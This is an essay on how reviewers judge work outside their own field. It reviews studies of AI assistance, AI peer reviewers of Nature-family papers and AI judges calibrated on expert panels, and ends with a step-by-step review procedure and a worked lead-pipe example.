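The confidence figure needs a definition, or each grader will use a different one. It could be the probability that a thorough check by several specialists would change the score by no more than one point. The organiser can then run this check on a random sample of items and see whether about 90% of the scores given with 90% confidence change by no more than one point.

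Graders should record how they reached each grade, such as by working out the answer, looking up a source, applying a rule on the form or going by general impression. If reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had written "not verified, would take more than five minutes" beside a question, the organisers could have sent it to someone who already knew that part of the subject.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical framework before they begin, which they could do at the top of the sheet. A developer could then see that the low scores came from someone who expects an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and decide whether the product should include one. Jafari and colleagues also recommend closer review when experts strongly disagree. The organiser could send an outside specialist any item on which two graders inside their field differ by two points or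 more, even if neither asked for help. The specialist should also review a few items on which everyone agreed, in case the graders share a blind spot.

Each psychiatrist in Jafari's study gave 2,880 scores, so spending an extra 30 seconds per score to fill in the sheet would have added 24 hours of work per person. Graders can save most of that time by recording their field and framework once for each type of question and completing the other entries only for a sample, for high-stakes items, and for anything near or outside their field.

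Some graders will still write "inside" without noticing that they have left their field, so the organiser should compare these entries with a description of their experience that each grader wrote before starting. A psychiatrist who described twenty years on a hospital ward and no work with chatbots should have to explain an "inside" in the last column.

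## Using AI to help reviewers outside their field

A reviewer with a question outside their field can now ask an AI tool instead of waiting for a specialist. The tool often improves the reviewer's work, sometimes to a specialist's standard. But it doesn't seem to make people better at noticing their own mistakes, and it removes the clumsy wording that might have warned a reader that the reviewer lacked expertise. AI assistance therefore solves the problem of judging outside one's field only when the reviewer, or someone else, can tell a good answer from a bad one.

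### What a tool can supply and what it can hide

An AI tool can find papers, explain terms and rerun calculations, which gives reviewers from outside a field much of the evidence and some of the skill they lack. It may also correct their habit of seeing every problem through their own specialty. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and their co-authors found that research staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while both groups produced balanced proposals when they used AI. A balanced proposal draws on both fields, though it can still be a poor one.

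AI can also hide a gap in a reviewer's knowledge. A toxicologist who asks for a paragraph on the discount rate in a cost estimate will get the right vocabulary whether or not they understand it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer AI explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was removed. A page of familiar terms could also encourage reviewers to claim more knowledge than they have.

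People can also trust an AI tool too little. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. An eminent expert working outside their field may be the most likely to ignore a correct warning.

### The GenAI wall

The best evidence on outsiders comes from a field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School and Stanford. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, asked employees of IG, a British financial technology firm, to do work that belonged to one group of them. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, gives the sizes of the groups:

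- 12 web analysts, who regularly wrote articles for the company's website (insiders)
- 26 marketing specialists, who knew the subject but didn't write the articles (near outsiders)
- 40 software developers and data scientists (distant outsiders)

All participants planned an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some of them AI tools, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores that Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and Rand report.

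| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders matched the insiders at planning. In writing, AI helped the marketing specialists match the insiders but barely helped the technology specialists, who scored about 3.4 with or without it. The two accounts disagree on whether 3.42 was their score with AI or without it, but the difference is trivial. The researchers call the point where AI stops closing the gap between outsiders and insiders the "GenAI wall".

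Interviews in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) suggested why the wall appeared. The technology specialists edited the AI's text as if it were technical documentation. They cut "marketing spin", made articles too short for search engines and deleted the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. Others pasted in what the AI had written. The marketing specialists had never written such articles either, but they knew what a good one looked like.

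AI also cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22. If the technology specialists saved as much time as the others, they produced equally weak articles about four times as fast. A convener who gives AI tools to distant outsiders may likewise get more pages of review without better judgement.

If half of each group had AI, only about six web analysts wrote with it, too few to rule out a real difference between them and the marketing specialists, despite the near-tie. The experiment was in 2024, and a stronger model might write an article that needs no editing. The executives also scored the articles by the company's idea of good marketing, which some readers might not share. But newcomers to any field face the same problem, because their work is usually judged by that field's standards.

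Experts are warned that they are most at risk in neighbouring fields, but the marketing specialists probably succeeded in one because they shared standards as well as vocabulary with web analysts. An epidemiologist and a financial analyst may share some words but have different standards for a good model. So before letting a panel member rely on AI in a neighbouring field, a convener could check whether the member shares that field's standards. Someone from that field could prepare ten AI answers, put a serious error into five of them, and ask the member to find the errors. A member who can't find them shouldn't be approving the tool's answers.

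Planning is like deciding which considerations matter to a question, while writing requires many small judgements about what to keep. So when outsiders use AI, panels can probably trust their lists of issues more than their judgements of how serious each issue is.

### Whether people know how much the tool helped

In 2015, before chatbots were widely used, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had just looked up explanations online felt better able to explain unrelated topics. People using a search engine still had to read and combine the results, but a chatbot can do the whole task, so newer experiments are a better guide to what happens now.

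In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and then asked how many they had got right. In the second of two studies, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked without it. The researchers offered to pay people for assessing themselves accurately.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
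| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| Score people thought they got | 17.1 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 | −0.1 |

AI raised performance and self-assessment by almost the same amount, so people overestimated themselves about equally with and without it. The headline of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* is therefore too strong. Koch's argument that AI widens the gap between self-assessment and performance relies on the first study, which had no comparison group of its own and borrowed one from earlier research. The second study is the better test, but the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the two groups may have differed in patience.

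A panel chair still has reason to worry about confidence in individual answers. People using AI were 86% confident in their right answers and 83% confident in their wrong ones, compared with 78% and 73% for people without it. The AI users made fewer mistakes but were about ten points more confident in the ones they made. Resolution, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was poor in both groups, so confidence would not have helped a chair much in finding the errors.

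People who knew more about AI were slightly worse at judging their own scores. The correlation was only about 0.2 in both studies, but it's a reason not to assume the panel's most skilled AI user will be the most careful one. Aalto University reports that most users asked ChatGPT one question per problem and accepted the answer. On average, people using AI scored slightly below ChatGPT alone, which got 13.65.

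The problems needed no specialist knowledge, so the experiment can't show what happens when people leave their field. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that situation because it tested people with little or no biology experience on difficult biology questions. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both groups were overconfident, but the AI group was less so, presumably because it got more answers right. The models working alone often scored higher than the people using them.

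A panel member's edits may make an AI tool's answer worse, as the technology specialists' edits apparently did at IG. A convener can check for this by giving the same test questions to the member alone, the tool alone, and the member with the tool. If the tool alone does best, the panel should see its answer separately, with a label, and shouldn't treat the member's approval as a second opinion.

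A panel member who gets a good answer from an AI may also not understand it, and may have to defend it in discussion without the tool. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested four versions of a chatbot on 85 students. With the standard version, students felt they understood the material well but learned the least. When the chatbot had them explain the material themselves, they judged their own understanding most accurately but had to work harder. They learned the most with a version that gave hints. The students were learning a concept and solving a puzzle, so the results are only suggestive for senior experts.

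*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that heavy or unreflective AI use weakens people's monitoring of their own thinking. Because the review was designed to collect negative effects, it can't show how common they are. Zhang's participants are a counterexample.

### AI reviews of Nature-family papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, Kim, Yoon and colleagues studied what AI tools do well and badly as reviewers by having scientists rate each criticism separately. Earlier research mostly checked whether AI and human reviewers reached the same verdict, which is a weak test because human verdicts vary so much. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent some submissions to two committees in 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half the papers the other had accepted.

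The researchers chose 82 papers with public human reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI models reviewed the version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen, with access to the supplementary files and any computer code. Then 45 scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

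| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any of the models, but more of their correct points were minor. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best humans and the other two models roughly matched them.

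The combined measure probably overstates the models' performance, because Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers averaged nearly nine, including small corrections that lowered their percentage. In total, the best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. An author who wanted every important problem found would have learned more from the best human reviewer, but an editor with time to read only five comments might have preferred GPT-5.2's.

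The models were most useful for laborious checks. Scientists often praised them for catching statistical problems and for reading the code. One scientist was impressed that a model had compared a paper's equations with its code and admitted not doing this regularly because it takes so long. About 26% of the models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct.

The AI reviewers' most common weakness was unfamiliarity with a field's norms, which accounted for 54 of the scientists' 260 comments on weaknesses. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at the CERN laboratory keep such material inside their collaboration. Levy and Varley would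 say that the model lacked a sense of the field's guardrails.

A reviewer from another field is likely to pass on this kind of error. A biologist who believes in open data would find the criticism reasonable and might score the paper lower because of it. The biologist would not know that physicists see the matter differently, and the model would not flag it. The criticism might still have merit, since a field's custom can be bad and insiders may be too used to it to notice. The panel should record the objection as a question about the field's custom, not as a flaw in this paper.

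Another 37 comments were about models missing something in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air quality in China didn't correct for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. An outsider can often catch this type of mistake by searching the paper before repeating the claim, but they can't look up a field's unwritten standards in the same way.

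Asking several models is a poor substitute for asking an insider. When the researchers paired criticisms from two models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, since two identical lists of five points would match on 5 of 25 pairs, or 20%, while two identical lists of nine points would match on only 11%. Even so, 21% suggests that the models made largely the same points. Using more models still helps, because all three together raised 46% of a typical human reviewer's criticisms, compared with 27% for a single model. But if three models agree that a physics paper should have published its data, they may all lack the same piece of knowledge.

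Developers have released stronger models since then, so the percentages are probably out of date. Models' knowledge of field standards may improve more slowly than their statistical checking, because researchers rarely write those standards down.

### AI judges that copy an expert panel

Another approach is to teach an AI judge the standards of a panel of experts, so that it can grade far more material than they could. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how Forum AI, which builds such judges, does this for AI answers about the news:

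1. Senior experts assess real AI answers and explain their reasoning in interviews.
2. A small team turns the interviews into written standards with rating scales.
3. Other experts apply the standards independently to a set of answers, and a senior expert settles their disagreements.
4. Engineers adjust the AI judge until it reproduces the experts' labels.
5. The team compares the judge with the experts on answers it hasn't used for the adjustments.

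The method requires the experts to agree well enough with each other and the judge to match the labels they agree on. Krippendorff's alpha measures the experts' agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. F1 measures how well the judge matches the agreed labels, penalising both missed cases and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1. On whether an answer was politically neutral, the experts' alpha was 0.72, above the team's target of 0.67, and the judge's F1 was 0.86, above the target of 0.70. On which way the non-neutral answers leaned, the experts' alpha was 0.65, just short of the target.

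Expert guidance made a large difference. The judge's agreement with the experts in identifying bad sources was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance. Two judges that AI agents had designed without the experts' standards or labels scored 0.03 and 0.30. But the experts' labels were also used to score the judges, so this shows that the first judge had learned the experts' standards, not that the standards were right. The FUSE comparison of an AI judge with specialists has the same limit.

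If the experts used to calibrate the judge were judging outside their field, the judge would learn their mistakes and still pass both tests. This could happen even with Forum AI's carefully chosen panel. Its experts came from intelligence, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and academia, and the questions included energy and environmental policy. One neutrality standard forbids treating a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one. To apply it to an answer about nuclear power, an expert has to know which claims the evidence supports, and a foreign-policy analyst may not know that.

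Suppose the experts label 1,000 answers and all miss the same fault in 100 of them. An AI judge that copies the experts will score 100% against their labels, although it is wrong about a tenth of the answers. A judge that gets every answer right will score only 90%, and the engineers will adjust it until it makes the experts' mistakes. Testing it on new answers won't reveal the problem if the same experts label those too.

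A human panel that lacks expertise in a field might grade a few hundred answers, but an AI judge can repeat the panel's errors on millions. The AI judge also gives a grade where an expert might have abstained. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might set different targets, and they plan to test this with more experts. To test for errors caused by judging outside one's field, the additional experts should come from the fields the first panel lacked.

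An organisation can reduce the risk by having experts mark each label as inside, near or outside their field, as on the record sheet for graders. It can add "outside" labels to the calibration set only after a specialist has checked them. When experts disagree, it should also consider their fields before taking a majority vote, which Forum AI uses as a last resort.

### Rules and records of AI use in review

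Organisations have taken different positions on AI in peer review. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health banned reviewers of grant applications from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly to protect confidentiality. Kim and colleagues report that the AI conference AAAI-26, by contrast, used AI reviewers on all 22,977 main-track submissions, and that the journal *NEJM AI* is trying them in a "Fast Track" process.

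Confidentiality is a good reason for a ban, but it has little to do with trespassing. An organisation can protect confidentiality by providing a secure tool and still have reviewers approving claims they can't check. A rule that allowed AI only for polishing prose would be a poor way to reduce trespassing, because it would let outsiders sound like specialists while stopping them from using AI to look for missing evidence or wrong sums. When an organisation runs the tool itself and shows the AI's review separately, readers can at least see which claims came from a person.

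Policies could ask reviewers to disclose their AI use, but people may not know how much they use it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on 47% of tasks, although people had predicted 33%. On easy tasks, they used it 38% of the time, compared with a predicted 20%. The participants weren't peer reviewers, and predicting AI use is different from reporting it afterwards. Still, a form that reviewers fill in as they work is likely to be more accurate than a general statement at the end. It should ask which judgements the tool affected, since "I used AI to assist with this review" could mean anything from fixing commas to supplying the main objection.

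### A procedure for reviewers

No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole, but there is some evidence for its parts.

1. *Judge first without the tool.* The reviewer writes down an answer, a confidence level, and whether the question is inside, near or outside their field. Koch likewise suggests that people make a prediction before seeing an AI's reasoning, so that they have something of their own to compare it with.
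2. *Ask the tool which fields the question needs.* The reviewer also asks what a specialist in each would check, and compares the answer with the convener's grid. This is closer to planning than to writing, so it should suit an outsider.
3. *Check what anyone can check.* The reviewer finds the passage, repeats the sum or opens the cited paper.
4. *Take the rest to an insider.* The most useful question is "Would people in your field treat this as a serious problem?" The insider should also see a few points the reviewer dismissed, in case the reviewer rejected good advice.
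5. *Close the tool and judge again.* The reviewer explains the new answer in their own words and records what changed. If they can't explain a point, they should pass it on as an unverified question.

Suppose a toxicologist on the lead-pipe panel has to assess a paper claiming that replacing the pipes would save more money than it costs. The toxicologist marks the question "outside" and is 70% confident that the claim is right. The tool then lists three objections.

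| Tool's objection | How the toxicologist checks it | Result | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper leaves out the cost of repairing roads | Searches the appendix | The cost is there | Nothing |
| The yearly costs don't add up to the stated total | Uses a calculator | The total is 20% too low | Confidence falls to 50% |
| The discount rate of 3% is too low | Asks the economist | The rate is normal for such projects | Nothing, but the report shows the result at a higher rate |

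Without the checks, the toxicologist might have submitted three fluent objections, one of them false and another based on a misunderstanding of economics. They might have missed the wrong total without the tool. The economist only had to answer one question instead of reading the whole paper, which may be the tool's greatest practical benefit to a panel short of specialists.

The record is useful to the reviewer as well as the chair. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that learners handed less of their work to an AI assistant when they got feedback on how they were using it. After 20 reviews, the toxicologist could see how many of the tool's objections in each field held up when checked. If nearly all the statistical objections hold up but only half the economic ones do, the toxicologist will know to take the economic ones to the economist first.
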